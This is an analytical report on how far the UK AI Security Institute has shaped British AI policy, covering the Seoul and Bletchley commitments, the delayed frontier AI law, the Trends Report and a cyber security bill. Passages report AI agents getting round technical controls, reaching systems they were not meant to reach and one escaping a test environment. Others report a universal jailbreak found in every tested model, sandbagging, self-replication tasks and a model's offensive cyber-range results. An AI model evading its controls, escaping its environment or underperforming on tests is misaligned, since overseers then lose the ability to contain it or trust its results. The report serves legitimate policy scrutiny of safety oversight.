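Finding a citation is about equally strong evidence in both rows, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence in the secret field. The result also depends on the starting probability. A checker who began at 20%, perhaps because the strategy had many authors, would reach only 40% after finding the same citation in the open field.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for the real institutes, so figures like 73% would be falsely precise in a real case. The formula is more useful as a reminder to ask how often the evidence would turn up without any influence, which is easy to forget after finding a citation. It also helps prevent double counting, because a checker can multiply the ratios for separate pieces of evidence only if one doesn't repeat another.

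### A worked example: the Seoul commitments

Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies" at the AI summit in Seoul that May. The companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing AI risks.

Since "we" may mean the whole British government, the claim to test is that the institute's own work led companies to make promises they would not otherwise have made. That would be false if others persuaded the companies or if the companies would have made the promises anyway.

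The text to check is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* of 21 May 2024. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that officials added more organisations on 7 February 2025, so today's list is longer than the one in the claim. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy from September 2024 that lists the original sixteen, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The archive labels the document a private company's proposal, but the document's first line is an announcement by the British and South Korean governments, which is a reason to read the text as well as the label.

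The companies' commitments in the text are all voluntary. Each company promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, that sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explains how the company will stay below them. In the extreme, if it can't stay below them, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

The claim passes on timing, because the institute was more than six months old when the summit opened. But it published its first technical test results only shortly before Seoul, as the UK AI Security Institute reported at the time. That was probably too late for the results to shape a text that sixteen companies had to agree on, though companies that had already dealt with its testers may have known its work earlier.

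The institute's name does not appear in AGORA's copy, which refers instead to "home governments", defined as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the sixteen signatories has its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory is its American parent, Google. The institute could still be involved as one of the third-party evaluators whose results companies should consider, or as a body that a home government considers appropriate. The text does not give the institute a central place, but two host governments seeking signatures from American, Chinese and Emirati companies had good reason not to name one country's agency, so the missing name is only weak evidence that the institute lacked influence.

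Some of the content can be traced to sources other than the institute. In the Seoul commitments, the companies affirm practices that include internal and external testing by simulated attackers, information-sharing, and investment in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats. American companies had made very similar promises to President Biden in July 2023, before the institute existed, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. The British government wrote in its press release for the summit that the Seoul commitments built on the American ones, on the G7 countries' Hiroshima Code of Conduct and on agreements made at the Bletchley summit.

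A voluntary pledge needs no public consultation or impact assessment, so the nearest thing to an accompanying document is the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). It says that "the UK and Republic of Korea have secured commitment" from the companies. Ilott and Leung used the same verb six months later, but the release credits the two governments. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired the leaders' session, and Michelle Donelan and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong Ho, were to co-chair the ministers' session the next day. The release quotes executives from most of the signatories, and none of them mentions the institute. The institute appears only in Lee's statement, where he hopes that companies will build networks with the "AI Safety Institute".

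The commitments have several plausible causes other than the institute. One is diplomacy by ministers and by South Korea, whose companies Samsung and Naver both signed. Another is that leading developers had already done much of what they promised. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI's representative said in the release that the commitments would spread practices like the Preparedness Framework, which her company had adopted the year before. The government wrote that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit, so the company may have acted on its own or because it knew what it was about to sign.

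These rival explanations account for some signatures better than others. Nine of the sixteen companies, counting Amazon's cloud business as Amazon, had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. The other seven were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. For a company with no framework of its own, the summit may well have made a difference. Even then, an evaluator using contribution analysis would have to divide the credit among two governments, the earlier agreements and whoever drafted the text.

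Independent confirmation is hard to find. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* also reported that the two governments had secured the commitments, but its wording is so close to the official wording that it adds little evidence. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised the pledge in the release, but he didn't say who had persuaded the companies, and he chaired the scientific report for which the institute supplied the secretariat.

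The verdict on the institute's influence is "no trace found" rather than "contradicted", because the institute's staff worked in the department that helped to run the summit and could have drafted or negotiated the text without being named. An early draft with their comments, or a company negotiator's account, could change the verdict. As a statement about the British government, the sentence is fair except that it leaves out South Korea.

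### The Bletchley testing agreement

The institute's fourth progress report refers to a "testing agreement at Bletchley", and Hogarth had said that the Taskforce's demonstrations and the government's risk paper got nine companies to agree to it. The text of that agreement is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of 2 November 2023. It says that leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, but no company undertook to give Britain access to anything. The statement gives governments a role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place for models developed "within their countries", which for most leading models means the United States.

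The statement names the institute, welcomes its creation and gives it the first task of building a testing process in time for the next models, so it qualifies as "named". It doesn't mention the demonstrations.

The promise of access came earlier. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak obtained it in May 2023 from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at a meeting in Downing Street. The Taskforce was then a month old and its first chair, Hogarth, had not started work. This timing is evidence against the idea that the demonstrations persuaded these three companies to accept testing, although they could still have needed persuading in November after making a general promise in May.

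Sunak announced the promise that June as "early or priority access". It was too vague to test, since a company could claim to have kept it by offering anything from a chat window to a full copy of the model. British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, but dropped the request after the companies refused. The aims of the tests were still in dispute in February 2024. The Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults (relayed in Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*).

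By the spring, the arrangement looked weak. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that favours legal powers for the UK institute, reported that four developers had promised access (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) and that three of them had failed to provide it for their latest models. Computer Weekly gave the same count and attributed it to an April report in Politico. *Safety first?* cited only "recent reporting", so the two accounts may well rest on one source. That May, the UK institute wrote of "real engagement" from companies but mentioned only one model that it had tested before deployment, which is consistent with Politico's count.

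The institute's access to models then improved. TIME found that by January 2025 it had tested at least three frontier models before launch, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. Five months later, Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, and the Bletchley statement did not require it to.

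## The promised AI law and a legal basis for the UK institute

Britain has no law dedicated to frontier AI, though it has passed narrower measures, such as one on AI-generated child abuse images. Labour promised a frontier AI law before it won the July 2024 general election, and that autumn the new government also planned to give UK AISI a basis in an act of Parliament. By early December 2026 it had done neither. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The nearest thing to one is an AI clause that ministers proposed in October 2026 for a cyber security bill.

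In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute's evaluations gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", and that the government had set out plans to put the institute "onto a statutory footing". They did not name a decision that the evaluations had informed, but a law on the most powerful models would be the clearest way for a government to intervene. Their first claim should therefore be checked against whether ministers relied on the institute's findings when they decided whether to legislate.

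### The decision to wait, 2023 to 2024

Sunak's government chose its approach before the institute existed. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors, as Professional Security's *MPs on AI* explains. The government did not plan to create an AI regulator. The Frontier AI Taskforce came a month after the white paper, so it could not have shaped this choice either. When the government founded the institute that November, it wrote that the institute's activity would be "informing and complementing" the white paper's approach, so it was asking the institute to support an existing policy.

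In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government kept the five principles. It accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but only once understanding of the risks had matured. Improving that understanding was the institute's job, so it could have a large part in the timing of a law. The response discusses the institute at length but had no published findings to cite, because the institute did not publish its first technical results until May. The verdict for this text is "named".

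The UK AI Security Institute gave another reason for waiting in its progress report that May. It listed among the core tenets of the government's AI strategy that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". The institute was repeating the government's reason for not legislating, an argument about economic growth that testing models could not have established.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not list an AI bill. Neither passage mentions the institute. Labour was in opposition when it made the promise, and the institute was advising Conservative ministers, so the institute's advice is unlikely to have been the main reason for the promise.

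### The promise of a statutory footing

The government confirmed its plans in a reply to the House of Commons science committee, which had examined AI regulation before the election. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary by a society for technology lawyers, ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed. They said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and that they would put the institute on a statutory footing.

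Ilott and Leung had described the plan as a critical step towards giving the institute "the power and independence required" to make AI safer. The government's stated aim, in SCL's summary, was more modest: to strengthen the institute's *voluntary* collaboration with developers. An act of Parliament can stop a minister from abolishing an office at will, but still give its staff no power to demand access to models.

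Campaigners have sometimes conflated giving the institute a statutory basis with making it a regulator. ControlAI, a group that wants the institute to become a regulator with enforcement powers, wrote that the government had already promised a move "from advisory to statutory body" in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the January 2025 growth plan for AI. But a statutory body can still be purely advisory. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued for a narrow bill on frontier AI safety and an independent statutory institute with no regulatory role, because enforcing rules would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

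Parliament had begun another session by May 2026, but the institute still had no statutory powers in November. That month, the committee of MPs listed this as the second of ten gaps in Britain's framework.

Ilott and Leung's statement accurately described the government's plan at the time, but what it predicted had not happened two years later. The verdict is "named" because ministers included the institute in their legislative plans, but SCL's summary of the reply does not attribute the decision to any of the institute's findings.

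### Praise for the institute in Parliament

Ministers have often mentioned the institute when MPs have asked about regulation. Some of these mentions show only that the government is doing something about AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 28 April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, wrote that Britain favoured regulating the great majority of AI systems "at the point of use", meaning by whoever oversees the hospital, bank or other setting where people use them. His reason was that AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications. He also said that the institute builds evidence to inform government decisions and had tested more than 30 models, but the policy as he stated it does not depend on either point.

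Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a similar exchange in the Commons on 20 May. An MP asked whether the government would change its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services, to deal with vulnerabilities linked to AI. The minister praised the institute, which had tested Anthropic's Mythos model before its release, then said the government would keep the bill under review. In another debate on the bill, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, the minister praised the institute's understanding of AI agents, then defended the bill's narrow scope by saying that earlier rules of this kind had also covered only services whose failure could threaten lives.

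Such praise is a straw in the wind at best, since it answers a worried question without committing ministers to anything.

### The cyber bill and the summer's incidents

Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026 is better evidence. By then he was minister of state for AI, reporting on several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he cited a finding that the institute had published in May: every five months since late 2024, frontier models had become able to handle cyber tasks twice as long with the same reliability, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. He argued that the ability to understand, secure and control these systems had to advance with them.

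A minister did use one of the institute's findings to explain why the government should do more, but the finding did not prompt his statement. Narayan devoted far more of it to the incidents, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had reported over the summer. Agents had got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not meant to reach and, in one case, broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. He said that lessons from these incidents would inform the country's cyber security framework, and that the institute would provide evidence and expertise for that work.

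The institute therefore contributed to the case for action partly through an accident in its own testing. It had deliberately given agents internet access in its test environment. After detecting the incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. This is useful evidence for policymakers, but Ilott and Leung had a different kind of influence in mind.

Five weeks later the government went further. In his 12 October statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan said he was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill, for example by having organisations identify and report near misses. The changes would also cover "loss of control", which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The institute would help plan the government's response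 to serious incidents with AI agents. Narayan called it the world's leading body of its kind, but this time he cited none of its findings. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a frontier AI bill.

Ministers tabled their amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require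 them to test their models and penalise those that refuse.

Smith wrote that the bill could cover such companies through their customers. If an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. She objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving 26 October as probably the only real chance to scrutinise it. Both accounts may be right, since a clause can grant wide powers that have little effect until ministers write the detailed rules.

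The order of events suggests that the incidents mattered more than the institute's test results. The institute published its finding on cyber tasks in May, the same month the minister would promise only to keep the bill under review. The main change between then and October was that agents had escaped their limits in practice. Politicians were also pressing for action. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported in September that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The institute's results may still have made officials readier to take the incidents seriously, or helped them to draft the clause. An internal paper from before the summer that proposed similar powers based on the May results would be close to conclusive evidence of the institute's influence.

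### What committees and outside reviewers concluded

Independent reviewers have mostly examined the institute's powers and access, not whether ministers follow its advice. Their conclusions still matter for the claim, because the institute needs access to a model to provide an empirical basis for decisions about it.

The Commons science committee raised this problem in *Governance of AI* (2024), its last substantive report before the election. According to Computer Weekly, the committee was concerned by reports that developers had not given the institute access to some models before release. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that the committee linked the problem to the institute having no power to compel developers. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to name developers that withheld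 models and to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, he also said that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models to the institute, which is a firmer commitment than anything in the text of that agreement.

A House of Lords committee also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, although it thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated, SCL reported. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute judged that UK AISI's approach was "so far failing to provide appropriate assurance" that AI systems were safe. It wanted UK AISI to have statutory powers instead of relying on voluntary access, and to work with sector regulators to test systems in the settings where people use them.

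The November 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee comes closest to assessing the institute's influence on policy. The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Another of the ten gaps the report identifies is the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. This is a weakness in the idea of an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". A minister might learn from test results that a model is dangerous, but without legal powers over its developer could do little except ask the developer to act.

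The committee's recommendations included targeted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wanted the government to decide which risks society should accept, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. The institute would then have an advisory role, and the government could act on its advice.

The government agreed with the 2024 committee that a law was needed. But less than three weeks after the 2026 report, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty either, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. The interview leaves little doubt about his position, though it isn't a formal reply to the committee. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee,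 maintained that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

### Why there is still no law

Growth policy is the oldest explanation for the delay, and the institute itself relayed it in 2024. The explanation persisted after the change of government. In a UK Parliament transcript of a committee hearing, the questioner asked the witness about the criticism that the AI Opportunities Action Plan had put innovation ahead of effective regulation.

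Relations with Washington offer another explanation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a short AI bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright. Artists and AI companies were then publicly disputing whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission. The original bill would have required companies to hand over their models to the institute for testing, so the copyright dispute also delayed the institute's powers, although it was unrelated to the institute's research.

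Ministers may also have disagreed. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling in October 2026 to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. These explanations are compatible, and each may have mattered most at a different time.

By December 2026 the main public argument was about access. Reynolds told the BBC that a law could leave Britain without the most advanced models, nearly all of which come from American and Chinese companies. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union. The EU has a law covering these models and Britain doesn't, so the difference of four percentage points is a very rough guide to how many more releases developers might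 delay or withhold under such a law. The EU also differs from Britain in its languages, its privacy rules and much else, and Britain's own 7% must have causes other than a frontier AI law.

The institute matters to this argument because of its need for models rather than its findings. The Guardian reported, and Constantin relayed, that officials feared the institute could lose early access to American systems if there were a new regulator. The fear is understandable, because the institute has no legal right to any model. But the voluntary arrangement has not prevented refusals either. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing in September 2026, and Narayan told Parliament the next month that retaining access to the most powerful models had taken weeks of work with the companies and the US government. A legal duty to submit models might end that uncertainty, or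 it might persuade companies to release their models elsewhere first.

The verdict on the "empirical basis" claim is "named" for the decision not to introduce a frontier AI law. Ministers mention the institute repeatedly, but their stated reasons for waiting concern innovation, the breadth of the technology, foreign competition and access to models. If the institute's tests had shown that the risks were small, ministers could have cited them to justify the delay, but they don't in the public statements above. The institute's directors warned the prime minister in November 2026 that AI could outrun human control, only weeks before Reynolds ruled out a law. Their warning was not a call for legislation, so Reynolds did not necessarily go against their advice.

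The public record supports the claim more strongly on the narrower question of cyber security. The verdict there is "used", based on the one finding that Narayan cited in September. It is not "changed the decision", because the summer's incidents would probably have pushed ministers towards amending the bill without that finding.

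## The Frontier AI Trends Report in later government documents

The finding that Narayan cited in September 2026 came from a post the UK AI Security Institute had published that May, not from its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The institute listed that report first among its ten achievements of 2025. When the report came out, the government promised in a factsheet that it "will be used to inform policy decisions". The promise doesn't name a decision, so it can't be checked as written. A fair test is whether, by early December 2026, the government had published at least one decision that cites the report or uses one of its findings.

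### What the report offered policymakers

The Frontier AI Trends Report brings together two years of the UK AI Security Institute's tests on more than 30 AI systems. Some of its results bear directly on questions ministers face. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The institute found that the odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times higher for those who used an AI model than for those who had only the internet.

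The institute also found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it tested, meaning a method of getting past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. One system took an expert 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The institute added that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

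The government would find it hard to base a specific rule on these results. The institute set out to show broad trends, not to compare models or developers, so a regulator could not use the report to act against a particular product. The institute also warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and it did not set out to recommend policies. A summary by the technology trade body techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, lists aims such as independent evaluation and safeguards that keep pace with capabilities, but these are too general for a minister to adopt or reject.

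Many officials probably knew the results already. The AI Security Institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser at the time. Officials with the original data had less need to cite the public version, so a missing citation is weaker evidence that the work had no influence than it would be for an outside research group.

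### Three citations, all from the House of Lords

Seven general web searches for later uses of the report returned about 20 results each. Each search paired the report's title with one of the following: government strategy, Hansard (the official record of Parliament), written questions, select committees, the human rights committee, the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, and a second edition.

The searches found three texts that quote the report. One is a briefing by the House of Lords Library, which prepares research for peers. The others are a short exchange in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) and the debate of 29 January in Hansard (2026).

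| Document | Date | What it quotes | Figure cited | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords Library briefing | For a debate on 8 January 2026 | Some abilities needed to evade human control are improving | None | Background |
| Hansard, question on superintelligent AI | 26 January 2026 | Warning about loss of control | None | A peer's argument for international safety controls |
| Hansard, debate on a moratorium | 29 January 2026 | The same warning | None | The same peer's argument for a moratorium |

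None of the three texts uses any of the report's numbers or records a government decision, which is a thin result for a publication the government promoted as "putting hard numbers behind a discussion".

The searches did not cover regulators' papers, risk registers or consultation documents, and they did not use the search engines of Hansard or the government's website. They also left out the full transcripts of committee hearings, such as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), in which the communications regulator Ofcom and two other watchdogs gave evidence. The searches therefore do not show that regulators ignored the report. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told peers on 26 January that the institute's findings would inform the work of existing regulators, and those regulators' papers would be the best place to test her statement.

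The Library prepared its briefing for a debate on whether advanced AI would remain under human control. Besides the quotation, the briefing cited the report in two footnotes, one on "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in a test) and one on the institute's job. Viscount Camrose called the briefing "very helpful" in the debate on 8 January, according to Hansard (2026), but no speaker mentioned the Trends Report.

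Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, twice quoted the institute's warning that, in the worst case, AI systems behaving in unintended ways could cause a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". On 26 January he used it to urge ministers to discuss safety controls with other countries, and three days later to argue for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. He left out the institute's statement that this outcome was uncertain.

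In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko said a moratorium would be unenforceable, a view he had reached after talking with colleagues at the institute and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research centre. Peers could therefore cite the institute for opposite conclusions.

In her answer to Hunt on 26 January, Lloyd called the institute's research "advice the Government listen to" and repeated the existing policy of regulating most AI at the point of use. On 29 January she said she could not speculate about further legislation.

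These citations are better evidence than praise from DSIT, because Hunt and the Library had nothing to gain from making the institute look useful. A citation by an independent regulator would be stronger still, because regulators make their own decisions. Hunt and the Library don't make government policy, so their citations show that the report helped a peer press ministers, but not that ministers relied on it.

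### Figures and phrases that resemble citations

Ministers have often said that the institute has tested more than 30 models. The report gives the same number, but later uses of it are not evidence that anyone had read the report, because ministers were already using the number before the report came out. Narayan gave it in a written answer on 28 October 2025, and Lloyd gave it on 17 November, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

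One of those later uses was also wrong. On 3 February 2026 Lord Leong, answering for the government, told peers that the institute had carried out more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months" (Hansard, 2026). The report's figure is for AI systems, not tests, and covers two years.

Lloyd's answers on 26 January contain another doubtful match. She told peers, without naming a publication, that the institute had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over 18 months, with further growth "almost certain". The Trends Report covers a longer period and warns against reading it as a forecast, so she may have been referring to a different document, or her officials may have simplified this one.

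The House of Lords Library quotes a written answer of 17 December 2025 in which Narayan described the risk of losing control of AI as "taken seriously by many experts" and worth watching closely. The Frontier AI Trends Report, published the next day, describes the risk in nearly the same words. Narayan's officials may have seen the text before publication, or both passages may come from earlier departmental wording.

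Leong's speech of 8 January also overlaps with the factsheet. Both describe a "long-term, science-led approach" that includes preparing for rapid progress with transformative effects on society and national security. DSIT was responsible for both texts, and departments reuse approved sentences whether or not research has changed their views. The matches are evidence of shared drafting, but only weak evidence that the institute's findings affected policy.

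By the middle of 2026, the institute's work on individual models was attracting more attention. Early speakers in a Lords debate, recorded in Hansard as *AI Regulation Bill*, cited the institute's testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview instead of the Trends Report. Some of the report's figures were also out of date. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, but a post by the institute in May gave a faster rate.

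A new edition could have updated the numbers. The UK government said in December 2025 that the report was "becoming a regular publication", but the UK AI Security Institute listed no second edition among its posts up to late October 2026.

### The labour-market assessment

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) was a good opportunity to use the report. It came out on 28 January, six weeks after the report, and opens with a section on how fast AI is improving. The assessment presents the plans of the new AI and the Future of Work Unit as its authors' own, so they probably worked there. Like the institute, the unit is part of DSIT, and it coordinates work on AI and jobs with the departments for work and pensions and for business.

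None of the assessment's 21 footnotes cites the institute. The assessment says that the length and complexity of tasks AI agents can do alone has doubled about every seven months in coding, cyber security and research. This figure comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. The evidence on professional work comes from a study of more than 1,300 tasks, in which the best model's output was at least as good as an expert's in nearly half of cases.

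Timing only partly explains the missing citation. One of the assessment's footnotes refers to a paper from December 2025, so sources were still being added in the month the Trends Report appeared. The difference in subject explains more, because the institute concentrates on security risks and the assessment is about ordinary work. The institute had also used METR's method for its own cyber estimate and referred readers to METR for other fields, so it was reasonable for the assessment to cite METR directly.

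Still, the missing citation is some evidence that the findings did not shape the assessment. AI and jobs is not a secret subject, and DSIT had good reason to promote its own institute's new report, so it would probably have cited the findings if it had used them.

The document mentions the institute once, as one of the bodies whose work could contribute to future indicators of AI progress. The verdict is therefore "named", but this is weak evidence of influence because one part of DSIT was naming another.

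Even if the assessment had cited the Frontier AI Trends Report, the citation would have been background, because the assessment reviews evidence and does not choose a policy. For example, it reports that job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in those with low exposure. It concludes that such patterns do not prove AI was the cause, and calls for better data and continuous monitoring.

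### The Future of Work Unit study

Five days later, on 2 February, the institute published a small experiment on the same subject. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* described the study as an early output from the unit's research arm, which is based at the institute. The Institute for the Future of Work, an independent research body, and experts from Educate Ventures helped design the tasks.

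The researchers studied how much AI improves people's performance on common work tasks. A US government catalogue of occupations sorts work activities into four categories, and they chose the most widespread activity from each. They recruited 500 people online, randomly assigned them the four tasks, and gave a random group access to a leading language model released in early 2025, while the others worked without AI.

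AI graders scored the answers, and people checked a sample. The table compares the group with AI to the group without it. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Task | Quality score | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
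| Organising and planning work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |
| Average of the four | +25% | No clear change | +61% |

Points per minute is the score divided by the time taken, so a 25% higher score and 61% more points per minute together imply that people with AI took roughly 22% less time (1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.78). The study was too small to tell a difference of that size from chance, so its average for time does not show that AI saves no time.

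The planning result is also uncertain because human and AI graders agreed less on that task than on the others. Their agreement score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with at least 0.82 on the other tasks. Unreliable marking can hide a real effect. The researchers instead suggested that AI is weaker at open-ended work such as writing strategic proposals. They called all the results preliminary and said they could not tell whether gains on single tasks would make whole occupations more productive.

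Ministers announced the unit before the study's results were published, so the published results can't have prompted them to create it. The assessment also came out before the study and doesn't mention it. On 3 February, the day after the study was published, a peer asked what the government was doing to reassure workers who feared for their jobs. Leong mentioned the new unit and investment in skills, but not the study (Hansard).

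The institute said it was extending the study to more activities and to AI agents working with little human help, but its list of posts up to late October includes no follow-up. MPs may have used the results since then. One place to check is the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), which held its first hearing in April.

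### Verdict on the factsheet's promise

The verdict is "no trace found", within the limits of the searches. Lord Hunt's speeches and the Library's briefing don't justify a verdict of "used", because they aren't government decisions. Nor is the verdict "contradicted", because the factsheet set no deadline and officials may have relied on the underlying results in private. The verdict would change to "used" if a consultation response or regulator's paper cited one of the report's findings as a reason for a decision.

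## UK cyber security guidance and the law on AI-generated child abuse images

In April 2026 a British regulator cited UK AISI's findings, but these came from a test of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, not from the Trends Report. Anthropic announced the model, which can find and exploit software flaws largely on its own, on 7 April. Within weeks, ministers, regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, all issued warnings or advice.

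UK AISI works with the NCSC on cyber security. It also reports that it helped shape a law on testing whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse. In both fields it deals directly with the people who write the guidance or the law, so its influence should be easier to trace than in most other fields.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

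A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so the institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its range "The Last Ones" represents a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the institute expected results to improve with a higher limit.

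Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the institute drew no firm conclusion about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. In May the institute reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

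The tests were easier than a real attack in several ways. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside them, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

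### The letter to business leaders

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis published an open letter to British businesses, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Ministers don't assess models, so "we" may again mean the whole government, or someone at the institute may have drafted the sentence.

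The ministers also wrote that, according to the institute, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, says the institute had "internally estimated" a doubling time of 4.7 months in February, down from 8 months the previous November. The ministers were therefore using the institute's work on this acceleration a month before it published a full account. This is better evidence than the quotation about Mythos that whoever drafted the letter probably had material from the institute itself.

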